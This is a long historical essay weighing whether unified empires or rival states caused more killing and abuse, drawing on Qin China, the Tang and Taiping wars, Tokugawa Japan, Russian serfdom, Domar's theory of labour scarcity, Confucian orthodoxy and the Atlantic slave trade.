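Army sizes are easier to estimate than deaths, and they give some indication of how much of a society's effort went into fighting. Around 100 CE the Roman empire had 360,000 soldiers in a population of about 60 million, or 0.6 percent. That is close to Qing China's 0.5 percent in Koyama's comparison of mobilisation rates, and far below France's 2 percent in 1695.

Rome is an even better comparison because we can compare it with its own past. The Republic was at war in 291 of the 310 years from 410 to 101 BCE. Once the conquests were mostly over and no equal remained around the Mediterranean, the share of people under arms fell to about a ninth of the Republic's 5.3 percent. Rivalry did not always mean a large army, though. Europe in 1600 was as divided as ever, yet England had only 0.45 percent of its people in the army, less than either empire. The French figure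 comes from the middle of a major war, and Koyama notes that under 1 percent was normal for settled farming societies.

Taxes fit the same pattern. Ko and colleagues estimate that in 1750 European states collected an average of 58 grams of silver per head, or 27 percent of the cost of bare subsistence, while the Qing collected about 12 grams, or 6 percent. Official revenue understates what people paid, since Europeans also owed dues to lords and tithes to the Church, and Chinese magistrates charged unofficial fees to run their offices. But the Chinese fees would have to be much larger than the European dues and tithes to make the totals equal. The argument from order therefore has good support for its premise that preparing for war makes rulers press harder on their own subjects.

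### What it cost to unify

Unification rarely came by agreement. Victoria Hui's *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005) compares early modern Europe with China's Warring States, which fought each other from the fifth century BCE until Qin completed its conquest in 221 BCE. States in both systems formed alliances against the strongest power, but these worked in Europe and failed in China.

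Hui does not think Qin was bound to win. For a long time it was one of the weaker states. It then conscripted and taxed its peasants directly and put conquered land under appointed officials, so that each conquest helped fund the next. It also bribed its rivals' ministers and broke up their alliances by deceit. European kings more often hired mercenaries on credit and sold offices to pay the interest, which left even the winners weaker. On her account, China was unified by a state that had become unusually good at coercing its own population as well as its enemies.

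The reported death toll of Qin's wars is very high. Qin gave its soldiers higher rank for the enemy heads they took. The Han historian Sima Qian records 240,000 enemy dead at the battle of Yique in 293 BCE. He also reports that Qin killed some 400,000 men of the state of Zhao at Changping in 260 BCE, most of them after they had surrendered. Modern estimates of the region's population at the time run from about 20 million to more than 40 million, so Changping alone would have killed roughly 1 to 2 percent of the population. Ancient battle figures are notoriously inflated, and Qin had reason to boast. Archaeologists have opened a pit near the battlefield with about 130 skeletons, which supports the account of a massacre but doesn't show how many died.

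Consolidation into fewer states also made wars less frequent but worse, even before full unification. The historian Cho-yun Hsu counted only 38 years without war in the 259 years from 722 to 464 BCE, when many small states were competing, and 89 in the next 242 years, when a few large ones remained. But armies in the later period were many times larger, and campaigns lasted for years.

How much of this killing unification caused is debatable. If Qin had failed, the seven main states would presumably have gone on fighting, so some of the deaths at Changping should be attributed to division. Unification can fairly be blamed for the extra killing in a war to the finish, when the winner means to absorb the loser and has no use for its army. Where a region repeatedly reunites, the deaths from each collapse and reconquest also count. Qin fell within fifteen years of its victory, and the Han had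 to win a civil war to restore the empire. The Sui and the Ming also reunified China by force, as did most of the founders in between.

### What it cost when unity broke

In 755 An Lushan, a general of nomadic descent who commanded the Tang dynasty's north-eastern armies, rebelled and took both capitals. The war lasted until 763. The Tang registers listed about 53 million people in 755 and about 17 million in 764. Steven Pinker used the difference, 36 million, as the death toll in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Adjusted for world population, that toll made the rebellion the worst event on his list, ahead of both world wars.

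But a register counts the people whom officials can find and tax. After the war the Tang court no longer controlled much of the north-east, where former rebel generals kept their own provinces and sent in no census returns. Families had fled south and did not want to be on a tax list, and many of the clerks who kept the lists were gone. White, whose website Pinker had used, cut the toll to 13 million in his later book, which would still be about a quarter of the population registered before the war. No one has a good way to choose between 13 million and the other numbers in the range.

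The end of the Han raises the same problem. Official records show the population falling from more than 50 million to 7 million in the third century. The demographer Cao Shuji, whose series Ko and colleagues prefer, estimates that 23 million people were alive late in that century. On his figures, China lost more than half its people over several decades, from all causes, while the official records imply a loss of more than five-sixths. Even the corrected loss is larger than nearly any in European history.

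In the Taiping war of 1851–64, rebels led by Hong Xiuquan, a failed examination candidate who believed he was the younger brother of Jesus, captured Nanjing and held it for eleven years. The usual estimate is 20 to 30 million dead, or 5 to 7 percent of a population of about 430 million. Some Chinese demographers put the loss above 70 million. The larger estimates depend on population figures from before and after the war, and the historian Ho Ping-ti thought the official figures after 1850 were close to worthless. Ko and colleagues regard all premodern tolls as highly speculative but think recent research supports the high estimates for the Taiping war, the Mongol invasions and the fall of the Ming. In all such wars, most victims died of hunger and disease, which spread when armies ate the grain and drove farmers off the land.

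The Qing state survived the Taiping war by letting provincial officials raise their own armies, and it lasted until 1912. Europe's greatest wars of the same century killed far fewer people than this single rebellion inside a unified empire. So a breakdown of order could lead to mass killing without the dynasty collapsing completely, and a long-lived empire could have several such breakdowns.

People who favor order can cite the 13 million deaths after 755 as evidence of how much good the central power had been doing before it failed, while people who favor rivalry can cite them as evidence of the danger of relying on one power that can fail everywhere at once. Which reading is better depends on what the alternative to the Tang would have been. The Tang looks excellent compared with permanent anarchy, but much less so compared with a lasting system of medium-sized states like Europe's, each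 with its own army and granaries.

### Tyranny or chaos

Two people who spent years estimating death tolls came to opposite views about whether too much government power is worse than too little. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist Rudolph Rummel coined the word *democide* for a government's killing of unarmed people, including by executions, massacres, deliberate famine and forced labour, but not the killing of soldiers in battle. For each regime he collected published estimates, set a low and a high bound, and chose a figure between them. His total for 1900 to 1987 was about 170 million, more than four times his figure for battle deaths. He later raised it to 262 million by adding China's famine under Mao and deaths under colonial rule. He concluded that governments kill more of their own people when their power is less checked.

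White's book ranks the hundred deadliest events he could find, from antiquity to the present. He gathered published estimates and counted everyone who died as a result of each event, including soldiers and people who starved because a war had wrecked the harvest. More of these events happened because authority broke down than because rulers used it. He contrasts dictators who killed hundreds of thousands with upheavals like Russia's Time of Troubles around 1600, or the Mexican Revolution, in which nobody had enough control to stop the dying.

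Both methods have drawn criticism. Rummel's figure for the Soviet Union, about 62 million, is several times what most historians have found since the archives opened. Tomislav Dulić re-examined the estimate for Tito's Yugoslavia in 2004 and judged it far too high, because Rummel had mixed poor sources with good ones and extreme claims had raised the range. White is open about being an amateur who works from other people's books, and for ancient events those books often repeat a chronicler's guess. His classification of events also depends on judgement. He counts the Taiping war as chaos, but Qing troops were exercising a government's authority when they starved out a Taiping city and killed the survivors. Because he counts events, a small revolution also counts as much as a famine that killed tens of millions. His book and the findings of Ko and colleagues cannot confirm each other, because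 they took their death tolls from him.

White and Rummel disagree partly because they count different deaths. White counts a peasant who starves while caught between two armies, but Rummel counts him only if a government intended his death. It may well be true that unchecked governments commit most deliberate murder and that disorder causes most deaths.

Neither Rummel nor White was comparing one ruler with many. Rummel uses "unchecked" to mean unrestrained by courts, elections and a free press inside a country. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all had powerful foreign rivals, and Hitler was the only one whose rivals brought him down. Rummel's evidence, discounted for its exaggeration, is a warning about any government that its own people can't restrain, whether the world is divided or united. On this account, a universal ruler is dangerous if he is a despot, as Kant expected him to be. White's evidence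 is a warning about governments that fall apart, and the same empire can be despotic and later fall apart.

### Japan before and after unification

Japan offers a comparison between division and unity in the same land and people. From 1467 until the late 1500s, regional lords fought each other for territory in a period named Warring States after China's. Three warlords ended it. Oda Nobunaga burned the monastery complex on Mount Hiei in 1571 and killed thousands there, and in 1574 his army burned to death about 20,000 members of a Buddhist league at Nagashima. His successor, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, confiscated weapons from the peasants in 1588, completed the unification in 1590, and invaded Korea two years later, starting a war that lasted until 1598. Tokugawa Ieyasu won the contest to succeed him in 1600, and his family governed as shoguns, or military rulers, until 1867.

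After a last siege at Osaka in 1615 and a rebellion at Shimabara in 1637–38, Japan had no significant war for more than two centuries. Its population perhaps doubled in the first century, to about 30 million. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, some 260 lords kept their own domains and soldiers. To deter revolt, the shogun allowed most of them only one castle each and made them leave their families in his capital as hostages.

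The same government treated Christians much more harshly. It banned Christianity nationwide in 1614, when there were perhaps 300,000 Christians. Over the following decades, officials killed several thousand and tortured others until they renounced the faith, in some cases by hanging them head down over a pit. Every household had to register with a Buddhist temple, and in some regions people had to tread on Christian images to prove they were not Christians. Many of the rebels at Shimabara were Christians, though heavy taxes had also driven them to revolt. The shogun's forces killed nearly everyone in the rebel castle, some 37,000 people by the traditional count.

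Tokugawa law also made the status of outcasts hereditary and more rigid. Outcasts were people whom others shunned because they slaughtered animals, tanned leather or handled the dead. The stigma had been looser and more local before the Tokugawa. In the eighteenth century the authorities tightened the rules on how outcasts could dress and mix with others, and the status remained in law until a new government abolished it in 1871.

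Japan is the clearest success for the pacification argument, though at least one form of cruelty hardened there even as the level of war fell. It is less clear how much of the peace unity alone explains, since Japan is an archipelago with no steppe on its border, and its neighbours also had a long peace after the Manchu conquest of China. The war that brought down the last shogun's forces in 1868–69 killed perhaps 10,000 people, about 0.03 percent of the population. The domains kept governing their own territory while the central government changed hands, so farmers could still plant and grain still moved. A unified order that leaves working governments beneath it may collapse much less severely than the Tang did.

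### Adding up wars and collapses

An example with invented numbers shows that the answer depends on how long each kind of disaster lasts and how many people it kills. In this example, a region's population stays at 100 million. While divided, the region fights three wars a decade, each of which kills 0.3 percent of the population, or 300,000 people. Over 250 years that makes 75 wars, whose death tolls add up to 22.5 percent of the population. Under one ruler, the region has no wars in the same period except one collapse, which kills 20 percent.

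Unification results in slightly fewer deaths, but the gap nearly disappears if each war kills 0.3 percent of the people who survived the earlier wars and no births replace the dead. The wars then kill 20.2 percent of the original population, and small changes to the assumptions about the empire reverse the result.

| Invented case, over 250 years | Share killed, simply added |
|---|---|
| Divided: 75 wars at 0.3% each | 22.5% |
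| United: one collapse at 20% | 20% |
| United: one collapse, plus frontier wars at 0.02% a year | 25% |
| United: two collapses at 20% | 40% |
| United: one collapse at 0.03%, as in Japan | 0.03% |

The divided region loses 0.09 percent of its people a year. An empire whose collapses each kill 20 percent of its people matches that rate if they come about 222 years apart, and exceeds it if they come more often. Because the death toll of An Lushan's rebellion is disputed, nobody can say with confidence whether imperial China's rate was higher or lower than the divided region's.

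If collapse becomes impossible, the united region loses people only in frontier wars, and with no frontier it loses none. The divided region loses 22.5 percent of its population to war over 250 years and 90 percent over a thousand. The 90 percent figure means 90 million war deaths in a population that keeps renewing itself. On war deaths, the two regions were nearly even when empires could fall, but now the pacification argument is overwhelming.

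But collapse also ended whatever the government was doing to its own subjects, and under a ruler whom nobody can remove, that would continue. Whether he reduces killing overall depends on the rate at which he kills. Rummel's 170 million deaths, over 88 years and an average world population of somewhat under three billion, come to about 0.07 percent a year, and his total is probably too high. At 0.1 percent a year, the ruler would kill slightly more people than the wars he prevents, and at 0.01 percent he would kill a ninth as many.

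## Exit and rivalry as checks on abuse

If the harm done by a ruler nobody can remove depends on how often he kills, it matters what would restrain him. Supporters of rivalry look for that restraint outside his borders.

### What neighbours do to a ruler

According to the competition argument for rivalry between states, a ruler who abuses his subjects loses people and revenue, and his critics can point to a better-run neighbour.

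The option to leave limits how badly a ruler can treat a family. Suppose life at home is worth *h* to the family, life abroad would be worth *a*, and moving would reduce that by *c*, which includes the loss of its house and the risk of capture. The family stays as long as *h* is at least *a* − *c*, so its ruler can make life at home worse until *h* falls to that level, but if he goes further he loses the family. A universal empire lowers *a*, because little remains outside it except wilderness and hostile tribes, but neighbours who are just as harsh lower *a* too. A ruler who is losing people can either make life at home better or raise *c* with guards, passports and punishments.

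David Hume gave an early version of the argument in a 1742 essay on the rise of the arts and sciences, writing that nothing helps learning more than "a number of neighbouring and independent states, connected together by commerce and policy". AdamSmithWorks' *Institutional Competition and the Scottish Enlightenment* traces how Adam Ferguson extended the point to political life in 1767. Hume had already partly done so. He argued that in a large state, each act of violence falls on a part far from the majority, who don't notice it, and discontented provinces don't rebel because none knows what the others will do. In a small state, everyone hears of an abuse at once, and people see too much of their prince to revere him. These advantages come from small size, though, and a large state that left real power to its localities might have some of them.

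In the first volume of *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), Edward Gibbon argued that a modern tyrant would feel some restraint from the example of other kings, the advice of his allies and the fear of his enemies, and that anyone he wanted to punish could find safety and a new career abroad. But Rome's empire filled the world its subjects knew, and once one man controlled it, "the world became a safe and dreary prison for his enemies". Gibbon's footnote mentions a Roman knight who tried to flee to the Parthians under Tiberius and got no further than the straits of Sicily. Gibbon supposed that Tiberius let him off because the attempt was too hopeless to inspire others, but Tacitus, his source, says that Tiberius forgot about him.

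Gibbon called the years from 96 to 180, when Rome had a run of conscientious emperors, the happiest in human history, but he thought that happiness depended on the character of one man and that nothing restrained the next. Hume estimated that Europe had had about 200 absolute princes at any time over the previous two centuries, or 2,000 rulers at twenty years a reign. He judged that none was as bad as Tiberius, Caligula, Nero or Domitian, four of the first twelve Roman emperors.

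Hume's count of monstrous rulers is weaker evidence than it looks. Ivan the Terrible, whose men killed thousands in Novgorod in 1570, ruled during the two centuries Hume covered. Much of what we know about bad Roman emperors comes from senators and others who hated them. Hume himself gave some of the credit to modern education and manners. A petty German prince also had less power to act like Nero. Even if the count were sound, division alone would not reduce the average person's risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a third of all rulers are monsters, in empires and small states alike. Over the centuries, a third of all lives would then be lived under monsters in both systems. Division lowers that share only if it makes monsters rarer or lets their subjects move to better rulers.

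Against this argument, Hume also wrote that China's emperors neglected their army because they feared no neighbour much, so they had to restrain their officials to avoid a general revolt that the army could not put down. He knew little about China, but the low Qing taxes and the many rebellions fit his account quite well. A ruler without rivals escapes the check they provide, but he may be more vulnerable to revolt because he has less need for a strong army.

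### Writers and their censors

The best evidence for exit as a check on abuse concerns writers. Mokyr describes early modern Europe as having a *market for ideas*, in which thinkers competed to persuade one another and to win patrons. Mokyr (2005), in *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*, argues that the Enlightenment set off the changes in technology and institutions behind nineteenth-century growth. Political division was one condition for the market for ideas. Cultural unity, which Koyama stresses and Mokyr also requires, was another. Scholars across the continent read each other's work, much of it in Latin, so a scholar who left his country kept his audience.

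Mokyr's examples include Comenius, Descartes, Hobbes and Bayle. Comenius, a Protestant bishop and educational reformer, lost his home when the Habsburgs suppressed Protestantism in Bohemia and Moravia, and he kept working in Poland, Sweden, Hungary and Amsterdam. Hobbes fled to Paris in 1640 because he feared Parliament. When *Leviathan* angered the French clergy and exiled English royalists, he returned to London and lived under Parliament's republic. Pierre Bayle left France for Rotterdam in 1681 and published his attacks on religious persecution there. The French authorities imprisoned his brother, who died in his cell in 1685.

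Authors who could not leave a state could sometimes publish their work in another. The Roman Inquisition put Galileo under house arrest in 1633 and forbade him to publish, but a Dutch printer published his last major book in Leiden in 1638.

Some fugitives were less lucky. Michael Servetus, who denied the Trinity, escaped from a Catholic prison in France in 1553 and went to Protestant Geneva, where the city council burned him a few months later. Giordano Bruno wandered through Geneva, France, England and Germany for about fifteen years before he accepted an invitation to Venice. His host denounced him, Venice handed him over to Rome, and the Inquisition burned him in 1600. Catholic and Protestant governments were enemies, but both punished people who denied the Trinity. Historians also know mostly about the writers who escaped, because those who were caught wrote less.

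These stories show that exit saved individuals, but not whether it changed rulers' policies. France is a good test of that. Louis XIV revoked the toleration of Protestants in 1685 and forbade them to emigrate, but more than 150,000 of perhaps 800,000 left, taking their skills to England, the Dutch Republic and Prussia. If losing subjects makes rulers change their policies, this loss should have changed Louis's. Yet French Protestants did not regain legal recognition of their marriages and births until 1787.

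The Qing emperors of China prosecuted writers they suspected of disloyalty, in cases historians call *literary inquisitions*. One of the earliest concerned Zhuang Tinglong, a rich man who bought an unfinished history of the previous dynasty and paid scholars to complete it. The text referred to the Manchus, the Qing rulers' own people, in ways the court found insulting. Zhuang was dead by the time an informer reported the book, so officials dug up his body. By 1663 they had executed about seventy people, including some who had only printed or sold copies.

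In RealClearHistory's *The Legacy of Autocratic Rule in China* (2016), Koyama summarizes his research with the economic historian Melanie Meng Xue, which assumes that autocrats use persecution to frighten potential opponents. If so, a persecution should affect many more people than it punishes. In *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, Xue and Koyama (2019) looked for such effects in the cases from 1661 to 1788, using the number of local charities to measure people's willingness to cooperate. They used a method called *difference-in-differences*, subtracting the change in prefectures without a case from the change over the same period in prefectures with one. The difference is the effect of persecution, provided that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

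Exposure to persecution reduced the number of charities in an average prefecture by 38 percent, and people in the affected prefectures still report less trust in others. An earlier version of the study, Koyama and Xue's *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital* (2016), also found fewer notable scholars. In a companion study, *The Literary Inquisition* (2015), they matched affected places with similar unaffected ones and found that fewer candidates sat the civil service examinations afterwards. They also used the 1982 census to trace lower literacy to the inquisitions.

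The matching matters because informers found more to report in places with many scholars, and those places might have changed differently even without persecution. On the other hand, the comparison may understate the total damage, because scholars in untouched prefectures also heard about the Zhuang case and may have been frightened by it. The evidence that persecution did wide and lasting harm is fairly strong.

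The study cannot show that unity caused them. Every prefecture in it belonged to the same empire, so it compares persecuted places with places that were spared, not one state with many. The link to unity depends on people having nowhere to go, but escape was sometimes possible. Zhu Shunshui, a scholar loyal to the fallen Ming, settled in Japan in 1659 and became an adviser to one of its most powerful lords. He had to live among people who did not speak his language, whereas Bayle could keep writing in French in Rotterdam.

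How long abuses lasted is also a problem for the argument that rivalry checks them. The Qing cases ran for about 127 years and then faded under later emperors, with no rival state to force the change. The Spanish Inquisition lasted from 1478 to 1834, even though Europe was divided into rival states.

### Peasants who lost the right to move

Censors threatened a few thousand educated people, but *serfdom*, which bound peasants to a lord's land and made them work for him or pay him, affected tens of millions. Russia is the clearest case of peasants losing the ability to leave after a country unified.

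In the fifteenth century, Russian peasants could leave a landlord once they had settled their debts, and several principalities competed for people. Moscow absorbed its neighbours one by one, taking Novgorod in 1478, Tver in 1485, Pskov in 1510 and Ryazan in 1521. Over the same period and the century that followed, its rulers closed off the peasants' right to move:

- The law code of 1497 allowed peasants to leave only in the two weeks around St George's Day in late autumn, after paying a fee.
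- From the early 1580s the government declared "forbidden years", in which even this right lapsed. They soon became permanent.
- A decree of 1597 gave lords five years to reclaim a runaway. Later governments extended the term, to ten years in 1642.
- The code of 1649 removed the time limit. Lords could now recover runaways at any time, together with their families, and the peasants' children inherited their status.

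Much of the pressure for these laws came from minor landowners, cavalrymen who held estates in return for military service. They repeatedly petitioned the tsar, complaining that great lords were luring their peasants away. Competition between lords had been checking abuse within one country, as competition between states is supposed to do, and the cavalrymen asked the tsar to stop it. He had the power to do so across the whole territory. No prince could have done that in 1450, because a peasant might have walked into the next principality.

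Refuges on the frontier lasted longer, but the state pursued fugitives there too. The Cossacks of the Don, self-governing frontiersmen in the south, had a saying that nobody was handed back from the Don. In 1707 Peter the Great sent a prince with soldiers to collect the runaways. Cossacks under Kondraty Bulavin killed the prince and rebelled, and the army crushed them the next year. Serfdom lasted until Alexander II abolished it in 1861, when more than 20 million serfs lived on private estates.

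Western Europe seems to show the opposite. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, which left land empty and workers scarce. The English government capped wages at their old level and tried to stop labourers from moving. These measures largely failed because lords with empty holdings took in other lords' tenants and asked few questions. By 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared in England.

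This comparison supports the argument from rivalry less than it first appears to. English peasants escaped mainly by moving between manors within one kingdom, even though the king's law was against them. Competition among lords helped them, and the crown had too few officials to suppress it. Meanwhile, east of the river Elbe, where many independent rulers divided the land, serfdom grew stronger. A Polish statute of 1496 allowed only one peasant to leave each village per year. In 1653 the ruler of Brandenburg, the core of the later Prussian kingdom, confirmed the nobles' power over their serfs. Peasants who fled one of these territories often arrived in another with much the same law.

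### Why lords wanted serfs

The economist Evsey Domar proposed in 1970 that scarce labour causes serfdom. He got the idea from the Russian historian Vasily Kliuchevskii. From the later fifteenth century, Muscovy fought long wars that its taxes could not pay for, so the government gave its soldiers land to live on, but a cavalryman needed people to farm it.

Domar argued that when land is plentiful, landlords can live off peasants only if the peasants cannot leave. If good land is free and each family can grow 10 sacks of grain wherever it settles, a landlord who demands 3 sacks will have no tenants, because families can keep all 10 elsewhere. Even if the government gives landlords all the land, they still compete for scarce workers. Each extra family adds 10 sacks to an estate, so the bidding drives a family's earnings back up to nearly 10. But if the population grows until land is short,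 an estate might average 7 sacks per family while one more family adds only 4. Families will then work for 4, and the landlord keeps 3 from each without forcing anyone. Serfdom brings him little extra, and he may let it lapse.

Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and a class of landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, though any two can. The colonies of the American North, for example, had free land and free farmers but few landlords. But he treated government as a separate cause that his theory did not explain. He also admitted that western Europe after the Black Death was a problem for his theory, because labour became scarce there and serfdom did not return.

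*Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion*, an article reposted on Naked Capitalism in 2018, sets out the main rivals to Domar's theory. Michael Postan, and later Douglass North and Robert Thomas, argued that scarcity weakened serfdom because peasants could move to vacant farms or find work in towns. Robert Brenner denied that the ratio of land to labour explained anything, since labour became scarce in both eastern and western Europe, with opposite results. He attributed the difference to the balance of power between classes, particularly the strength of village communities in the west. Conning's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism* keeps Domar's idea but argues that the outcome also depends on farming technology and on who owned the land to begin with.

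Domar and Postan may both be right, because labour scarcity raises both what a lord gains by holding on to a worker and what the worker can get by running away. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right*, tested which effect was stronger in 11,349 Bohemian serf villages in 1757. They found more coercion where there was more land per worker. This relationship was much stronger when they also counted animal labour, and it weakened as land became more plentiful. All the villages lay in one serf society, so differences between kingdoms cannot explain the result, but the study also cannot show why Bohemia had serfdom in 1757 and England did not.

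Where peasants can leave easily, lords gain most from a law that stops them. The chance to leave protects people only while no authority is both willing and able to take it away. A unified state can do that more easily than quarrelling princes can, which is the strongest argument for rivalry in the Russian case. The main evidence against rivalry is the wars in Kliuchevskii's account, since Muscovy would have needed fewer cavalrymen without foreign rivals.

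Rivalry also helped end serfdom. Prussia abolished it by an edict of 1807, a year after Napoleon destroyed its army at Jena. Russia began to prepare abolition after losing the Crimean War in 1856. In both countries, defeat by a rival pushed the government toward abolition more than the flight of peasants had. Serfdom lasted 154 years in Brandenburg-Prussia, counting from the law that confirmed it in 1653, and 212 years in Russia, counting from the equivalent law of 1649. The gap is only 58 years, and it depends on the dates chosen, because Prussian peasants owed labour dues for decades after 1807.

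### One teaching for two thousand years

Unification might also lock in people's beliefs, so that nobody tries to end a cruel custom because nobody thinks it is wrong. MacAskill's main historical example, which the video channel A Happier World retells in a script based on his book, is ancient China. During centuries of conflict, Chinese thinkers formed what later writers called the hundred schools of thought. Confucians taught respect for parents and rulers, and held that people's duties to each other depended on their relationship. Legalists thought people were selfish and wanted heavy punishments and a powerful army. Mohists, the Confucians' main rivals for a time, held that people should care about others as much as about themselves. Qin followed Legalist advice and suppressed the competing schools once it had unified China. After Qin fell, Confucianism won, and every later dynasty embraced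 it until 1912.

The story fits the argument from rivalry well, because the schools had depended on rival courts. Confucius travelled from state to state looking for a ruler who would employ him. The kings of Qi supported scholars of several schools at their capital. Mohists were experts in defending besieged towns, a skill small states badly needed. Once there was only one court, a thinker it rejected had nowhere else to apply. Mohism disappeared as an organized school early in the Han period, and its texts survived mainly because Daoists preserved them.

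In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) lists the idea that history moves from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity" among MacAskill's contentious claims. The Chinese example is less rigid than a short account of it suggests.

Confucianism rose slowly. Emperor Wu is usually credited with its rise because he set up official posts for teachers of the Confucian classics in 136 BCE and founded an academy for them twelve years later. But in *Witchcraft and the Rise of the First Confucian Empire* (2014), the historian Liang Cai found that only 6 of the 77 most prominent officials of Wu's reign were Confucians. Confucians became powerful in the following decades, after a witchcraft scandal destroyed many leading families. Even then, Emperor Xuan scolded his heir for trusting them too much and told him that the dynasty had always mixed moral teaching with force.

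Buddhism and Daoism also flourished. Buddhism arrived from India under the Han and spread widely during the centuries of division that followed. The Tang emperors claimed descent from Laozi, the legendary founder of Daoism, and one of them added the book attributed to Laozi to the examinations. In 845 another Tang emperor turned on Buddhism. By the court's own figures, his officials destroyed 4,600 monasteries and returned about 260,000 monks and nuns to lay life. He died the next year and his successor reversed the policy, though Chinese Buddhism never regained all its wealth. The episode shows that a single ruler can quickly attack a belief throughout an empire, and that the next ruler can easily end the campaign.

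The orthodoxy changed. The version that students memorized in later centuries came from Zhu Xi, a philosopher who died in 1200 while the government was banning his teaching as false. A Mongol emperor made Zhu Xi's commentaries the basis of the examinations in 1313. They remained so for nearly 600 years, well short of two thousand, until the court abolished the examinations in 1905. *History as Evolution* (Xue, 2026) studies the same history by using poetry to measure how the presence of Buddhism, Daoism, folk religion and filial piety (devotion to parents) changed over time.

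Some values that harmed people did last. Under the Tang law code of 653, a son who struck his father faced beheading, while a father who beat a disobedient son to death faced a year and a half of forced labour. The Qing code preserved the same imbalance until the dynasty's last years. The rule had by then survived long periods of division as well as unity, and the Jurchen state that held the north in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries had modelled its own code on the Tang one.

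Europe had its own orthodoxy for more than a thousand years while dozens of kings fought each other. Hume saw this difficulty and answered that the medieval Church was really one large state within itself, which allowed only one philosophy in the schools. If he was right, control over beliefs depends on how many authorities can enforce them, rather than on how many kingdoms there are.

### When leaving works, and for whom

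A border protects a fugitive only if someone on the other side will let him in. Rival rulers have agreed to return runaways since at least the thirteenth century BCE, when Egypt and the Hittite empire included mutual extradition in their peace treaty, which also forbade punishing those who were returned. In 1938 delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss Jewish refugees from Germany and Austria, and almost none of the countries agreed to admit many more. The next year Cuba, the United States and Canada refused to take the passengers of the liner *St. Louis*, more than 900 people, most of them Jewish. The ship returned to Europe, and about a quarter of the passengers died in the Holocaust.

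Two twentieth-century governments that were losing people responded in opposite ways. East Germany lost about 2.7 million of its roughly 18 million people to the West between 1949 and 1961, then built a wall that kept the rest in for 28 years. The wall fell two months after Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans in September 1989. In southern China, people were fleeing to British Hong Kong in large numbers in the late 1970s, and provincial leaders argued that guards alone would not stop them. Beijing let the province try freer economic rules at Shenzhen, next to the border. According to A Happier World, average income in the city rose two-hundredfold over forty years, and the experiment inspired reforms across the country. As the competition argument predicts, better conditions in a nearby territory pushed a government to reform, though the reforms brought prosperity without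 political freedom.

Leaving can also help the ruler. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that leaving can weaken the complaints of those who stay. If the most determined critics go abroad, the people who remain have fewer leaders.

People with skills or money find it easiest to move, so rulers have most reason to compete for them. Frederick William of Brandenburg, who had confirmed the nobles' power over their serfs in 1653, invited the French Protestants in 1685 and offered them tax exemptions, building materials and their own churches. His serfs got no such benefits, because they could not easily leave. Competition for mobile people may make life worse for the rest, who must pay the taxes that the newcomers do not.

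Slaves could seldom escape across a border, and American laws for the return of fugitives made it harder still. Rivalry between states occasionally helped them. In 1693 the king of Spain offered freedom to slaves who escaped from the English colonies to Florida and became Catholics, and in 1738 the governor there settled about a hundred of them in a fortified town called Mose. Spain wanted to weaken the English and gain militiamen, and it continued to hold slaves itself.

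Married women faced a different obstacle. A wife who fled a violent husband in eighteenth-century England for France was still under his authority, because French law also put wives under their husbands' authority. Living among many states did not help her as long as their laws agreed about wives. Farm animals could not leave unless an owner drove them across the border, and they were still his property on the other side.

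## Rivalry as a cause of abuse

Borders seldom helped slaves, and rivalry between states may have led to more abuse. On one view, it gave rulers reasons to enslave and persecute people they might otherwise have left alone.

1. Some cruel practices bring a state money, soldiers or followers.
2. A state that gives up such a practice alone loses ground to rivals that keep it.
3. Each state therefore keeps the practice, even if every ruler would prefer a world without it.
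4. Where several rulers compete for the same territory, none has a secure enough hold on a vulnerable minority to gain by protecting it.

The first three steps describe what game theorists call a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two crowns trade in slaves, and each outcome is scored by how much a crown likes it. If both trade, each scores 3. If both stop, each scores 4, because they save the cost of forts and escorts and perhaps ease some consciences. If only one stops, it scores 1, and its rival, with the market to itself, scores 6. Each crown does better by trading whatever its rival does, since 3 beats 1 if the rival trades and 6 beats 4 if the rival stops. So both trade and score 3, although both prefer 4. One ruler over both countries could end the trade in both and get the 4.

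The dilemma exists only if the rulers would prefer that everyone stop trading slaves. If stopping together scores 2 instead of 4, both crowns trade because they prefer to, and a single ruler would do the same. How much blame rivalry deserves therefore depends partly on whether the rulers ever wanted the trade to stop. Neither version includes a score for the enslaved.

### How crowns and kings fed the Atlantic slave trade

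Historians estimate from the records of some 36,000 voyages in the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade Database that ships took about 12.5 million people from Africa between 1501 and 1866. About 10.7 million survived the crossing, so roughly one in seven died at sea.

European governments fought each other for shares of this trade. The Dutch West India Company seized the sugar region of north-eastern Brazil from the Portuguese in 1630, found the plantations short of workers, and captured the Portuguese slaving fort at Elmina, in what is now Ghana, in 1637. England, France and Denmark also chartered companies. Even Frederick William of Brandenburg, who welcomed the French Protestants, founded an African company in 1682 and built a slaving fort near the Dutch ones. Spain had few African posts, so it sold foreigners the contract to supply its colonies with slaves. Britain won that contract in the treaties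 that ended the War of the Spanish Succession in 1713, with the right to deliver 4,800 slaves a year for thirty years. Governments thought the trade strengthened them in war, because it trained sailors and the taxes on sugar helped to pay for fleets.

But there is little sign that any European crown wanted to stop before the late eighteenth century, so for most of the slave trade's history Europe's rulers were not taking part against their will. The trade also grew quickly without much rivalry. From 1580 to 1640 the kings of Spain also ruled Portugal, and in the first quarter of the seventeenth century Spanish and Portuguese ships carried more than 99 percent of the captives. The number of people taken from Africa rose to 353,000 in that quarter-century, from 152,000 in the previous one. It reached 1.9 million between 1751 and 1775, when several nations competed, but Europeans were also buying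 far more sugar by then. Rivalry probably made the trade larger, but it can't explain why the trade began.

The dilemma was much harsher for African rulers. Europeans rarely marched inland to catch people, because tropical diseases killed them quickly and African states controlled most of the coast, so they bought captives whom African armies, raiders and courts had taken. In 1526 Afonso I, the Catholic king of Kongo, complained to the king of Portugal that merchants were carrying off his subjects, even the sons of nobles. He wrote that he wanted the trade in people to end, but he soon settled for inspectors who checked that merchants bought only people whom Kongo's law counted as slaves. Traders could also buy from his neighbours.

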